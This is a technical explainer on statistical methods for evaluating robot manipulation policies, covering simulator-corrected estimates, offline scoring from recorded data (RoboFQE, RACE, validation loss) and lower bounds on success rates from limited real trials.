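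Statisticians introduced this method in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. In one early use, people classified a few images of galaxies, a computer-vision model classified many more, and the images classified by both showed the model's average error.

### The estimate and its variance

Let $Y_i$ be the real score in scene $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated score in the same scene. With $n$ paired scenes and $N$ extra scenes that the tester only simulates, the estimate is

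$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The second term, called the rectifier, is on average the difference between the real and simulated means. Adding it to the simulated mean therefore gives the real mean on average, however bad the simulator is, provided that the paired and extra scenes are both drawn at random from the distribution the tester cares about. If the extra scenes are easier and raise the simulated success rate by five points, the estimate will be five points too high, and more trials won't fix it.

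The same estimate can be written as the real average plus an adjustment:

$$\hat\mu=\bar Y+(\bar f_{\text{extra}}-\bar f_{\text{paired}}).$$

In the example, the real average was 62%. The simulated rate was 78% in the paired scenes and 80% in the extra ones, which suggests that the paired scenes were slightly harder than usual. The estimate therefore rises by two points, to 64%. Simulation helps only by correcting for luck in which scenes the tester drew.

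How much it helps depends on the variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

Running more simulated trials shrinks only the last term. The other depends on how often the two results in a pair differ, which the totals of 31 and 39 don't reveal. There might be ten scenes where only the simulated trial succeeded and two where only the real one did, or eight of the former and none of the latter:

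| Method | Standard error | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 0.069 | 50 |
| 50 pairs, 12 disagreements (10 and 2) | 0.067 | 53 |
| 50 pairs, 8 disagreements (8 and 0) | 0.053 | 83 |

With 12 disagreements, the average squared difference is 12/50, or 0.24. Subtracting the square of the average difference, $0.16^2$, gives a variance of 0.214, only slightly below the 0.236 of the real results alone. With eight disagreements, the variance is 0.134. The estimate is 64% in both cases, but the thousand simulated trials add as much precision as three more real trials would when there are 12 disagreements, and as much as 33 more would when there are eight.

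### Right on average, wrong on each trial

A simulator can predict success rates well and still be useless for this correction. For example, a policy may succeed half the time from every starting arrangement, both in reality and in simulation, because its sampled movements vary. The simulated rate is exactly right, but the two results in a pair agree only by chance. The variance of their difference is 0.5, twice the variance of the real results, so the corrected estimate is worse than the real average. The tester could do better by using the simulated rate alone, but would need real trials to find out that it is accurate.

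Simulated success rates can correlate strongly with real ones even when the results of individual trials often differ. *SceneRig* (2026), which builds simulated scenes from single images, compared real and simulated results for two fine-tuned policies on five tabletop tasks, with ten real trials of each policy on each task. Real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.92 across the ten policy-task pairs, but individual results matched in only 69% of trials. With scenes built by SimFoundry, the correlation was 0.84 and 54% of results matched.

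If a tester pooled those 100 trials, the 31% disagreement would make the corrected estimate less precise than one from the real trials alone, unless the simulated rate was off by more than about 24 points. This is because the variance of a yes-or-no result is at most 0.25, while the variance of the difference between the real and simulated results is 0.31 minus the square of the average error.

If the simulator has the right average and the policy has success rate $p$, the correction helps only when the fraction of pairs that disagree is below $p(1-p)$. This threshold is 25% for a policy that succeeds half the time, 9% at a 90% success rate and about 2% at 98%, so the simulator has to match individual trials more closely as the policy gets better.

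### SureSim on 120 toy groceries

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to two policies on a Franka arm, in a method they call SureSim. One was a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. The other was π0, fine-tuned to put a named object into a box using 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects.

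They gathered about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to make a 3D model of each from one image. The extra simulated trials used up to about 2,100 models from an existing library. Real trials scored 0.25 for a grasp that slipped, 0.5 for a successful grasp, 0.75 if the robot then failed to release the object properly, and 1 for completing the task. Simulated trials scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

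Badithela and colleagues took two steps to make the paired scores agree more closely. They used the same random seed in both settings so a policy's random choices would match. They also simulated 20 attempts with the object within a 2 cm square around its real position, and averaged the scores. For the policy that always succeeds half the time, averaging would reduce the variance of the difference from 0.5 to nearly 0.25, so the correction would do almost no harm but still wouldn't help.

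They repeated the analysis on 100 random selections of 60 pairs, with these average results:

| Policy | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three of those positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

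For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulated objects reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Getting an interval that narrow from real trials alone would have required about 80 objects. Each object's score averaged five starting positions, so testing 20 fewer real objects saved about 100 attempts, or two and a half hours at 90 seconds each.

To set up the simulator, the team also had to align the robot and cameras, scan the background, model the objects and tune the lighting until the policies did as well as possible in simulation. A laboratory could reuse the scenes for later checkpoints, but each checkpoint would need its own paired trials because the simulator's error can differ between policies.

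In the three easier positions, π0's real scores averaged 0.983, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The policy's failures in simulation didn't coincide with its few real ones, so subtracting the simulated failures only added noise.

More simulation would not have helped much in any of these cases. With four positions, the interval for π0 stopped narrowing after about 500 extra simulated trials. When Badithela and colleagues reused the same objects to draw as many as 50,000 simulated results, the interval's width levelled off at a limit set by the 60 pairs.

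### Intervals that hold for small samples

The variances in the table suggest larger savings than the team measured. For the diffusion policy, the variance of the difference is about half that of the real scores, so 60 pairs with unlimited simulation should be as informative as over 110 real trials, but the team measured the equivalent of about 80. Part of the gap probably comes from the confidence method, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data.

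The method is WSR, the betting procedure used as an alternative to N-SCORE for comparing policies. To test whether the true mean could be $m$, an imaginary tester splits a dollar between betting that the mean is higher and betting that it is lower. If either half grows to 10 dollars, the tester rules out $m$ at the 90% level. The interval runs from the lowest value not ruled out to the highest. It is valid for any number of trials and requires only that the scores have known limits.

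SureSim turns each of the $n+N$ scenes into one number for this procedure. For an extra scene, the number is the simulated score. For a paired scene, it is

$$f_i+\frac{n+N}{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

The average of all these numbers is the corrected estimate, but with the paired scenes now included in the simulated average. With 60 pairs and 700 extra scenes, the multiplier is 12.7, so a single number could range from −11.7 to 12.7. The betting procedure has to allow for this range, whereas real scores alone always lie between 0 and 1.

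The original form of prediction-powered inference computes one interval for the simulated average and another for the rectifier, then adds them. This gave wider intervals for the same number of simulated trials, because the two intervals must split the permitted error.

The guarantee also depends on the extra objects resembling the real ones, and Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that their two collections do so only approximately. They removed library objects, such as plates, that had no counterpart among the real objects, but π0's average simulated score with four positions was still 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The correction therefore lowers the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to about 0.78. That estimate is too low if the 120 toy groceries are the objects that matter, but it may be closer to the truth than the real average if the library better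 represents the objects a robot will meet.

### Using only part of the correction

The adjustment for luck doesn't have to be applied in full. The tester can multiply it by a factor $\beta$:

$$\hat\mu_\beta=\bar Y+\beta\,(\bar f_{\text{extra}}-\bar f_{\text{paired}}).$$

This is a control variate, a long-established way to reduce variance. It equals the estimate above at $\beta=1$ and the real average at $\beta=0$. With plenty of simulation, the best choice is $\beta=\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)/\operatorname{Var}(f)$, which makes the variance lower than that of the real average by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired values of $Y$ and $f$.

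In the example with 12 disagreements, the best $\beta$ is about 0.56. The estimate becomes 63%, and the 50 pairs are worth about 64 real trials instead of 53. With eight disagreements, the gain is smaller, from 83 real trials to about 89.

But the tester has to estimate $\beta$ from the same few pairs. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores with a nonzero correlation, tuning $\beta$ helps only above a minimum number of pairs. If the correlation is zero, the tuned estimate is always worse than the average of the real scores.

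*Sim2Val* (2025) used control variates to estimate how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands, from 200 pairs of real and simulated runs and 400 additional simulated runs. It trained a very small neural network to predict the real error from the command and the simulated error, and used these predictions in place of the simulated error. *X4Val* (2026) extended the approach to unpaired real and simulated results, again by training a network to predict the real results.

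When Badithela and colleagues tried the control-variate method on artificial data with a known mean, its intervals were sometimes narrower than SureSim's, but as they added simulated data, the intervals contained the true mean less often than they should have. The method estimates a variance from the pairs and treats the estimate as exact, but with few pairs the estimate can be too low. A tester with real data can't tell when this is happening.

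*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) argues that in all such corrections, having few real trials limits how much even plentiful simulation can help. Its method uses simulators only to decide how much weight each real trial gets in the average. One test estimated how far from its target a small robot arm would put down a bucket, using up to 30 real trials and banks of made-up error distributions that didn't model the arm. Most banks gave a better estimate than the plain average, particularly in later trials, but a deliberately skewed one did not. Unequal weights can bias the result, and there is no guarantee yet of how close the method's practical weights come to the ideal ones.

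### Three sets of 20 pairs

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the same correction in MetaFine, a benchmark for precise manipulation. N-SCORE comes from a different paper with the same title. A user scans the workspace with a phone, and MetaFine turns the scan into a simulated scene. MetaFine then samples the starting arrangements and randomly chooses which ones the user must also run on the real robot, so that laboratories can't pick favourable scenes.

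To test this, the team had a Franka arm grasp an object shaped like the letter E. For both π0.5 and π0, they ran 1,000 simulated trials, three separate sets of 20 pairs, and 300 further real trials as a reference. The estimated success rates, in per cent, were:

| Policy | Real trials alone, three sets | Corrected, three sets | 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75, 55, 75 | 70, 66, 71 | 65 |
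| π0 | 65, 65, 55 | 57, 57, 62 | 60 |

The standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 11.5 points to 2.6 for π0.5, and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. Xu and colleagues conclude that the correction makes estimates from small real samples much more stable.

Their paired results give reason to doubt this. Across the 60 pairs, the real and simulated results disagreed 19 times for π0.5 and 15 times for π0. The variance of the difference between them is therefore 0.31 for π0.5 and 0.25 for π0, compared with 0.22 and 0.24 for the real results alone. By the variance formula, a corrected estimate from 20 pairs should be slightly less stable than the real average, with a standard error of about 12.5 points for π0.5 and 11 for π0. With errors that large, three estimates would fall as close together as the reported ones only about 4% of the time for π0.5 and 6% for π0.

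So the small spread was probably luck, although three sets are too few to be sure. The averages over all three sets also suggest that the correction didn't help, since real trials alone came slightly closer to the reference for both policies. For π0.5, real trials alone gave 68.3% and the corrected estimates gave 69.0%, against a reference of 65.0%. For π0, they gave 61.7% and 58.7%, against 60.3%. Repeating the experiment with 20 or 30 sets would show whether the small spread was luck.

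### An average can hide where the policy fails

All of these methods estimate a single average. In the SureSim experiments, π0's average real score was 0.983 over three starting positions of the object and 0.825 over four. If each position was equally likely, the average score in the fourth was about 0.35. Someone who saw only the 0.825, even with a narrow confidence interval, would not know that the policy usually fails to finish the task when the object starts in the fourth position.

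This hard position also explains why simulation helped. Simulated scores were lower there too, and that difference accounts for essentially all of the correlation between real and simulated scores. The simulator mostly corrected for how many of the 60 randomly chosen trials happened to use the hard position. A tester could have removed that chance variation without a simulator by running 15 real trials in each position. By a rough calculation from the published averages, this would have lowered the variance per trial from 0.138 to about 0.06, compared with 0.09 using simulation.

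SCAPE, a method from August 2026, estimates performance for particular scenarios instead of one overall average. In the earlier example, suppose half of the scenes contain mugs and half contain bowls, and the simulated success rate is 80% for both. In 25 paired trials with mugs, the policy succeeds 22 times in reality and 20 times in simulation. In 25 with bowls, it succeeds 9 times in reality and 19 times in simulation. The totals are still 31 real and 39 simulated successes, and the overall estimate is still 64%, but the corrected rates are 88% for mugs and 40% for bowls.

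Splitting the pairs by kind of object makes each estimate less certain. If all ten disagreements with bowls are simulated successes that failed in reality, the standard error for bowls is 0.10, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 20% to 60%. Matching the overall estimate's standard error of 0.067 would take about 58 pairs with bowls alone. With ten kinds of object instead of two, the original 50 pairs would leave five for each.

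A tester can get narrower intervals by assuming the simulator's error is the same for similar scenarios and applying one correction to all of them. For mugs and bowls, that would mean subtracting 16 points from both, giving 64% for each. This estimate would be 24 points too low for mugs and 24 points too high for bowls, and the narrower intervals would not reflect these errors.

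## Scoring policies from recorded data without running them

Correcting a simulator takes new paired trials for every policy. Most laboratories already have recordings of demonstrations and earlier trials, and several methods try to score new policies from these alone. The tester feeds recorded camera images to a policy and checks which actions it would have taken, without moving the robot. If the scores are accurate enough to find the best two or three of ten checkpoints, only those need real trials.

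An early version of this idea worked for robots that had learned to grasp objects by trial and error. Such a policy contains a Q-function, a network that takes an image and a possible action and predicts the chance of success after that action. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a Q-function gives higher values to feasible actions, after which a perfect policy could still succeed, than to catastrophic ones, after which it could not. Every action in a successful trial must have been feasible, but in a failed trial we can't tell which actions, if any, were catastrophic. The score therefore doesn't require labeling them. It is the average value of actions in successful trials minus the average value of all recorded actions. If 40% of the trials succeeded, and a Q-function averages 0.8 on actions in successful trials and 0.5 on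 those in failed trials, its average over all actions is 0.62 and its score is 0.8 − 0.62 = 0.18.

Irpan and colleagues scored 15 grasping policies on 4,000 recorded grasps. The policies' real success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, and their rank correlation with the scores was 0.94. The scores rank the policies but don't estimate their success rates, and the method needs a Q-function, which policies trained by imitation usually lack.

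### Why a good imitator can fail

Testers usually score an imitation policy by its error on held-out demonstrations, which are recordings not used in training. At each recorded image, they measure how far the policy's action is from the demonstrator's.

In a real trial, each action changes what the camera sees next. A policy that drifts a centimetre off the demonstrator's path sees an image slightly different from those in its training, and its next action may be worse. The held-out error misses this because the next image always comes from the demonstration. In a related result, Irpan and colleagues prove that if a policy makes a catastrophic mistake in an average fraction $\epsilon$ of its steps, and outcomes don't depend on chance, its success rate over $T$ steps is at least $1-T\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate, this bound guarantees at least 80% success over 20 steps but gives no guarantee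 over 500.

The error can also penalise a correct action. Suppose demonstrators pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left half the time and 10 cm to the right the other half. A policy that copies them by choosing a side at random will match a given recording half the time and be 20 cm away otherwise, so its average squared error is 200 cm². A policy that drives straight into the obstacle is always 10 cm away, so its average squared error is only 100 cm².

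Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared the error of 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 real trials of the green-ball task. Within each kind of policy, checkpoints with lower error succeeded more often. However, error and success both improved with more training demonstrations, and the number of demonstrations alone predicted success about as well as error did. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, error had no detectable relation to success.

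Across different kinds of policy, those with lower held-out error tended to succeed less often. With 200 training demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, whereas a useful error measure would give a negative correlation. The policy with the lowest error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of its 110 trials, and in 96% of its trials the arm never moved. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure because the person always moved. Staying still even lowers the error slightly, since it is the correct action during the pause at the start of many demonstrations. Cutting these pauses out of the training data raised success from 2 in 40 trials to 34 in 70, while the held-out error got slightly worse.

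The reversal arises partly because Cowling measured the policies' errors over different numbers of future steps, from 24 to 100. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both were measured over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. Counting only trials where the arm started moving, the success rates were 71% and 73%.

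Averaging over a whole demonstration also gives a brief grasp less weight than the long movement before it. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to mark the decisive moments, such as grasping and inserting, and measures the error only there. Across 27 simulated checkpoints, the error's rank correlation with success improved from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 is ideal. On real robots the results were less consistent when different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations, because a policy that imitates one person's style can have a high error when compared with another's.

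### Fitted Q evaluation in three steps

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) trains a new Q-function for each policy it evaluates. The Q-function estimates the chance of success if the robot takes a recorded action and that policy then chooses every later action. *RoboFQE* learns this function with fitted Q evaluation, an older method that researchers had mostly tested on problems without camera images.

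Let $x_t$ be the policy's input at step $t$ of a recording, $a_t$ the recorded action, and $r$ the final result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The network learns to make $Q(x_t,a_t)$ match the target

$$y_t=\begin{cases}\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\bar Q(x_{t+1},a')\big] & \text{before the last step,}\\[2pt] r & \text{at the last step,}\end{cases}$$

by minimising the squared difference. Here $\bar Q$ is an earlier copy of the network, which the training program updates from time to time. The discount $\gamma$ makes later successes count for less, unless it is 1. The action $a'$ comes from the candidate policy $\pi$. The recordings therefore supply what happened after each action, and the policy supplies what it would do next.

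Suppose a task consists of grasping a cup, lifting it and putting it on a shelf. In the recordings, 80% of grasps and 90% of lifts worked, and the others ended the trial in failure. At the shelf, people lowered the cup slowly half the time, which succeeded in 90% of cases, and otherwise dropped it, which succeeded in 30%. The candidate policy grasps and lifts like the people did, but at the shelf it lowers the cup slowly 80% of the time. With $\gamma=1$ and all values starting at zero, the Q-function develops like this:

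| Recorded action | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Lift | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lower slowly | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Drop | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first round, only the last step has a known result. In the second, the policy's chance of success at the shelf is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=0.78$, so a lift has an estimated chance of success of $0.9\times0.78=0.70$. In the third, the estimate for a grasp is $0.8\times0.70=0.56$. The candidate policy never ran, but its estimated success rate is 56%, compared with 43% in the recorded trials.

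The final estimate averages the Q-function over the recorded starting images, using the policy's first action for each. The estimate may not apply if the robot is used with starting arrangements that differ from the recorded ones.

### How accurate RoboFQE was

Deng and colleagues built the Q-function on DINOv3, a vision model pretrained on a large collection of images. Many robot recordings aren't labeled as successes or failures, so the team used a vision-language model to label them from the final image.

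The simulation tests used four sets of ten LIBERO tasks, with 750 recordings per set. RoboFQE's estimates were off by 2% to 6% on average. The best of three world models was off by about 8% on the three sets with shorter tasks and by 54% on the set with the longest tasks, where errors in the generated video had more time to build up. RoboFQE avoids that problem because it generates no video.

These percentages are errors in the discounted score, not in the success rate. Deng and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a success after 200 steps counts as 0.14 of a success. On the longest tasks, the policy succeeded 43% of the time, but its discounted score was 0.029. A faster policy would score higher than a slower one with the same success rate.

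They also ranked four checkpoints from a single training run on each set, and the correlations with the true discounted scores were between 0.88 and 0.96. With only four checkpoints, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 is −0.45 to 0.998 by Fisher's method.

The real-robot test used $\gamma=1$, so its estimates are success rates. An SO-101 arm had to stack coloured blocks in three tasks. The recordings were 150 demonstrations and 100 trials of an earlier policy. Deng and colleagues then estimated the success rates of three other policies and ran each 100 times per task. The real rates were 81% for π0.5, 58.5% for SmolVLA and 33% for a simpler imitation policy.

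| Method | Average relative error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFQE | 7.5% | 0.90 |
| Ctrl-World (world model) | 10.3% | 0.49 |
| WorldGym (world model) | 17.8% | 0.44 |
| Cosmos 2.5-AC (world model) | 24.5% | 0.68 |

RoboFQE's typical error was about five percentage points, which is good for a method that needs no new trials. Its advantage over Ctrl-World is uncertain because each figure averages only three training runs and the intervals overlap.

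The result is also surprisingly good given that the vision-language model judged only 83% of the recordings correctly. Some of its errors may have cancelled out, which might not happen on another task.

### Actions and situations missing from the recordings

Fitted Q evaluation can learn only about actions in the recorded data. To show what happens with other actions, Deng and colleagues evaluated a policy that moves randomly in the simulated tasks and never succeeds. On one set, RoboFQE scored this policy at roughly 0.18 to 0.25, similar to trained policies, and including it lowered the correlation from 0.93 to 0.54. No recording showed where random movements lead, so the network extrapolated from ordinary movements.

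The recordings also have to include failures. If every recording ends in success and $\gamma=1$, a network that outputs 1 for every image and action fits all the targets exactly, whichever policy supplies $a'$. Every policy would then get an estimated success rate of 100%. When Deng and colleagues trained RoboFQE on demonstrations alone, its errors in the LIBERO tests rose to between 19% and 31%. Adding 25 trials per task from half-trained policies brought the errors back down. A laboratory that has saved only demonstrations would therefore have to run some trials first.

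Even when recorded data includes failures, it covers some situations less than others. In the simulated benchmark CALVIN, a policy has to complete five jobs in a row. The policy that Deng and colleagues tested completed the first job in 96% of trials and all five in 76%. RoboFQE estimated 95% and 54%. It underestimated success on later jobs, probably because few recordings show the scenes that a robot meets after several successes. The world models were much less accurate, predicting that the policy would never complete all five.

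A policy's input can also omit something that matters. If the task is to put a block in a drawer and close it, the image of the closed drawer is the same whether or not the block is inside. A Q-function that receives only that image has to give both cases the same value.

### How RACE scores a checkpoint

*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, ranking checkpoints from one training run. It needs only held-out recordings of successful attempts. It modifies the ordinary imitation error by ignoring deviations that are normal among the recordings and giving less weight to whatever follows a large deviation.

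At each recorded moment $t$, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions. RACE measures its deviation $\delta_{t,g}$ from the recorded sequence separately for each group $g$ of movements, such as translation and rotation, because centimetres and degrees can't be added. It then finds the most similar moments in the recordings and measures how much the actions there differ from one another. A chosen quantile of those differences becomes the threshold $\eta_{t,g}$. The threshold is usually strict for placing a lid, where successful recordings agree closely, and looser for moving through empty space. For $G$ groups and $T$ moments, the score $S$ is

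$$w_{t,g}=e^{-\max(\delta_{t,g}/\eta_{t,g}-1,\;0)},\qquad p_t=-\ln\!\Big(\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}e^{-w_{t,g}}\Big),\qquad S=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,\prod_{u=1}^{t}p_u .$$

Any deviation within the threshold gets $w=1$. The middle formula combines the groups into one score per moment, giving low values extra weight. A low score at one moment then lowers the running product at all later moments. RACE averages $S$ over the recordings.

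Here are two imaginary policies with one group of movements and a threshold of 2 cm:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, deviation (cm) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Policy A, running product | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Policy B, deviation (cm) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Policy B, running product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Policy A ranks above policy B by the ordinary average but below it by RACE. If A's large deviation had come at the last moment, its score would have been 0.84.

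Kim and colleagues checked this behaviour by adding noise to a simulated policy that puts a lid on a box. They added either weak noise throughout the task or stronger noise only while the policy aligned the lid, and each raised the average squared error by about 2.5%. The weak noise reduced the success rate by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1%, while the noise during alignment reduced them by 40 points and 53%.

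### RACE on simulated and real checkpoints

The simulated test covered eight two-armed tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 checkpoints per run. Each checkpoint ran 200 times to establish its success rate. RACE scored the checkpoints using ten held-out demonstrations per task, and its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the success rates, compared with 0.52 for the training loss on the same demonstrations.

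Kim and colleagues also measured how much success is lost by choosing the checkpoint with the highest score. Their measure, normalised regret, is the gap between the best checkpoint's success rate and the chosen one's, divided by the gap between the best and the worst. RACE's average regret was 0.082, which would be a loss of about five percentage points if success rates ranged from 20% to 80%. Selecting by training loss gave a regret of 0.238. Nearly all of that came from two tasks, sorting cans and making coffee, so RACE's main advantage was in avoiding very bad choices. On three of the other six tasks, selecting by training loss gave better checkpoints than RACE.

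RACE is more reliable for making a shortlist than for choosing a single checkpoint. It ranked the best of the 12 checkpoints first in 44% of runs and in the top five in 95%. Evaluators could then choose among those five using real trials, perhaps allocated by active testing.

These results use settings tuned for each task, such as the number of similar moments to compare. With the same settings for every task, the average correlation across several kinds of reference recordings fell from 0.80 to 0.69. The lower figure is probably a better guide for a laboratory with a new task, because it has no success rates to tune against.

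The real-robot test used a Franka arm to run a diffusion policy and π0.5 on three tasks each. Each task had ten checkpoints with 30 trials per checkpoint, for 1,800 trials in all. For the diffusion policy, training loss and squared error tended to rank worse checkpoints higher, while RACE's ranking agreed with real success on all three tasks. For π0.5, the simpler scores did moderately well, and RACE did better. Kim and colleagues report that RACE's top choices were close to the best available for both policies.

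On one task, putting an apple in a bowl, RACE's rank correlation was 0.83, but its mean maximum rank violation was 0.23, so some of the checkpoints it put in the wrong order had very different success rates. Part of the error may be chance, since each success rate comes from only 30 trials. Adding successful trials of the final checkpoint to the reference recordings improved the rank correlation to 0.92 and the violation to 0.07, but collecting those trials requires running that checkpoint.

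Holding out demonstrations for scoring also leaves fewer for training. Each real task had 20 demonstrations for training and 30 for scoring, and a laboratory might have got a better policy by training on some of those 30.

### Comparing different kinds of policy

A RACE score depends on the length of the recording, so it can't be read as a success rate. If every moment scores 0.99, the total is 0.63 for a recording of 100 moments and 0.20 for one of 500. Kim and colleagues say that RACE gives only a relative ranking and that the selected checkpoints still need real trials.

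A tester also can't assume that scores for different architectures are on the same scale. Kim and colleagues divided the diffusion policy's movements into two groups and π0.5's into seven, one for each joint. If one group is completely wrong at a given moment and the rest are perfect, the formula scores that moment 0.38 with two groups and 0.78 with seven. They compared checkpoints only within one kind of policy. RACE would probably also miss Cowling's frozen arms, because it too takes every image from a recording in which the robot moves. Cowling suggests separately feeding the policy images of the arm at rest and checking whether its predicted actions would start a movement within a second. Nobody has yet shown that this check predicts whether a real arm will start moving.

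Huang and colleagues compared three architectures in simulation, and ranking them by their error at decisive moments gave the correct order. A random ranking of only three architectures would also be correct one time in six.

RoboFQE is better suited to comparing architectures, since it needs only the actions each policy would take and estimates the same quantity for all of them. The three policies in its real-robot test had different architectures, but all had trained on the same demonstrations, so their actions probably resembled the recorded ones. RoboFQE could still give an unreliable estimate for a policy that freezes. If a policy stays still whenever the arm is at rest, and staying still leaves the image unchanged, the update equation reduces to $Q=\gamma Q$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the only solution is zero, which is correct, but with $\gamma=1$, as in the real-robot test, any value satisfies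 the equation, so the estimate depends on the network's initialization and what it learned from similar images.

A more indirect score can compare architectures without looking at their actions. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal representation of the image and instruction in each recording to find the other recordings with the most similar representations. It then counts how many of these also have the most similar arm movements. If four of the ten nearest recordings are the same by both measures, the overlap is 0.4. The published score is a normalised version of this idea. A model scores well if it represents two scenes as similar when they call for similar movements.

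Across 12 vision-language-action models, the score had a correlation of 0.72 with success in simulation. On 40 real-robot tasks, the correlation was 0.83, but with only five policies tested, Fisher's method gives a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.99. The recordings have to come from a similar robot. For three models that control two arms, the correlation was 0.999 with recordings from two-armed robots and 0.25 with recordings from one-armed robots.

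The score can help someone choose a model to build on, because it can be computed before any robot training. Across eight vision-language models, it had a correlation of 0.68 with the success of the policies later built on them, while scores for answering questions about images had almost no correlation with it (−0.15). But the score is a single number per model, so it can't show which tasks a policy will fail.

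## Predicting performance in conditions that were not tested

Someone deciding whether to let a robot load the dishwasher needs to know how often it will fail, and a ranking of checkpoints doesn't show that. The most direct evidence is an unbroken run of successes. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least $p$, the run must be so long that a policy with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing it:

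$$p^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p}.$$

It takes 29 trials to show a success rate of at least 90%, 299 to show at least 99% and 2,995 to show at least 99.9%. At one minute per trial, 2,995 trials take about 50 hours. Testing 50 tasks would take about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks, and all the trials would have to be repeated for each new checkpoint.

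These figures limit only the risk of overestimating the policy, so 29 successes are enough for a lower bound of 90%, even though the two-sided interval for 30 successes in 30 trials extended down to 88%.

A very good policy can still fail such a test. If its true success rate is 99.9%, it has a 74% chance of succeeding 299 times in a row. A tester could instead plan 473 trials and allow one failure, which supports the same claim that the success rate is at least 99%, and this policy would pass 92% of the time. But the tester has to choose the plan before starting, because switching to the longer test after a failure gives a weak policy a second chance to pass.

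### Bounds from 50 trials

Few learned policies could succeed 299 times in a row, so it is more practical to ask what performance a few dozen mixed results can guarantee. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) computes lower bounds on the performance of policies trained by imitation.

For yes-or-no results, they start from the Clopper-Pearson bound. Because the number of successes is always a whole number, that bound usually holds more often than the promised 95%, which makes it lower than necessary. Vincent and colleagues remove the slack with a random number $U$ between 0 and 1. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials, their bound is the value of $p$ at which

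$$P(X<k)+U\,P(X=k)=0.95,$$

where $X$ is the number of successes in $n$ trials with success rate $p$. Setting $U=0$ gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. On average, no other bound with the same confidence underestimates the true rate by less.

The drawback is that two testers with identical results can report different bounds. After 4 successes in 50 trials, the bound could be anywhere from 2.8% to 4.0%, depending on $U$. If every trial succeeds, any $U$ above 0.95 gives a bound of 100%, even after a single trial. The method still achieves its 95% confidence level over many uses, but a claim of near-perfect reliability should rest on the version without the random number.

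For progress scores, the method bounds the whole distribution, because a policy with a good average can still do very badly now and then. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of the $n$ trials that scored $x$ or less, and $F(x)$ the unknown long-run share. With 95% confidence,

$$F(x)\le F_n(x)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every score }x\text{ at once.}$$

With 50 trials, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.17. If the robot got no more than halfway in 5 of them, the long-run share of such trials is at most 27%.

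Covering every score at once takes many trials at the bottom of the scale. Showing that at most 1% of trials fall below a given score would take about 15,000 trials, with none scoring below it. If the tester picks a single score before starting, 299 such trials are enough.

Vincent and colleagues tested the bounds on a policy that had been trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. When they added other objects that weren't red, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gave a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. When they added another red object, it succeeded in 4 of 50, for a lower bound of 3.5%. If a user needs a success rate of 60%, only the first setting qualifies.

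Each bound applies only to the environment in which its trials were run, with the same range of starting arrangements and the same objects, room and lighting throughout. The second red object was not in the policy's training data, but the testers put it on the table in 50 trials. Liao and colleagues' maps of one policy also cover conditions that were tested but absent from the training data. The bound of 64.1% would not have helped predict how the policy would perform with an untested object, such as a red mug.

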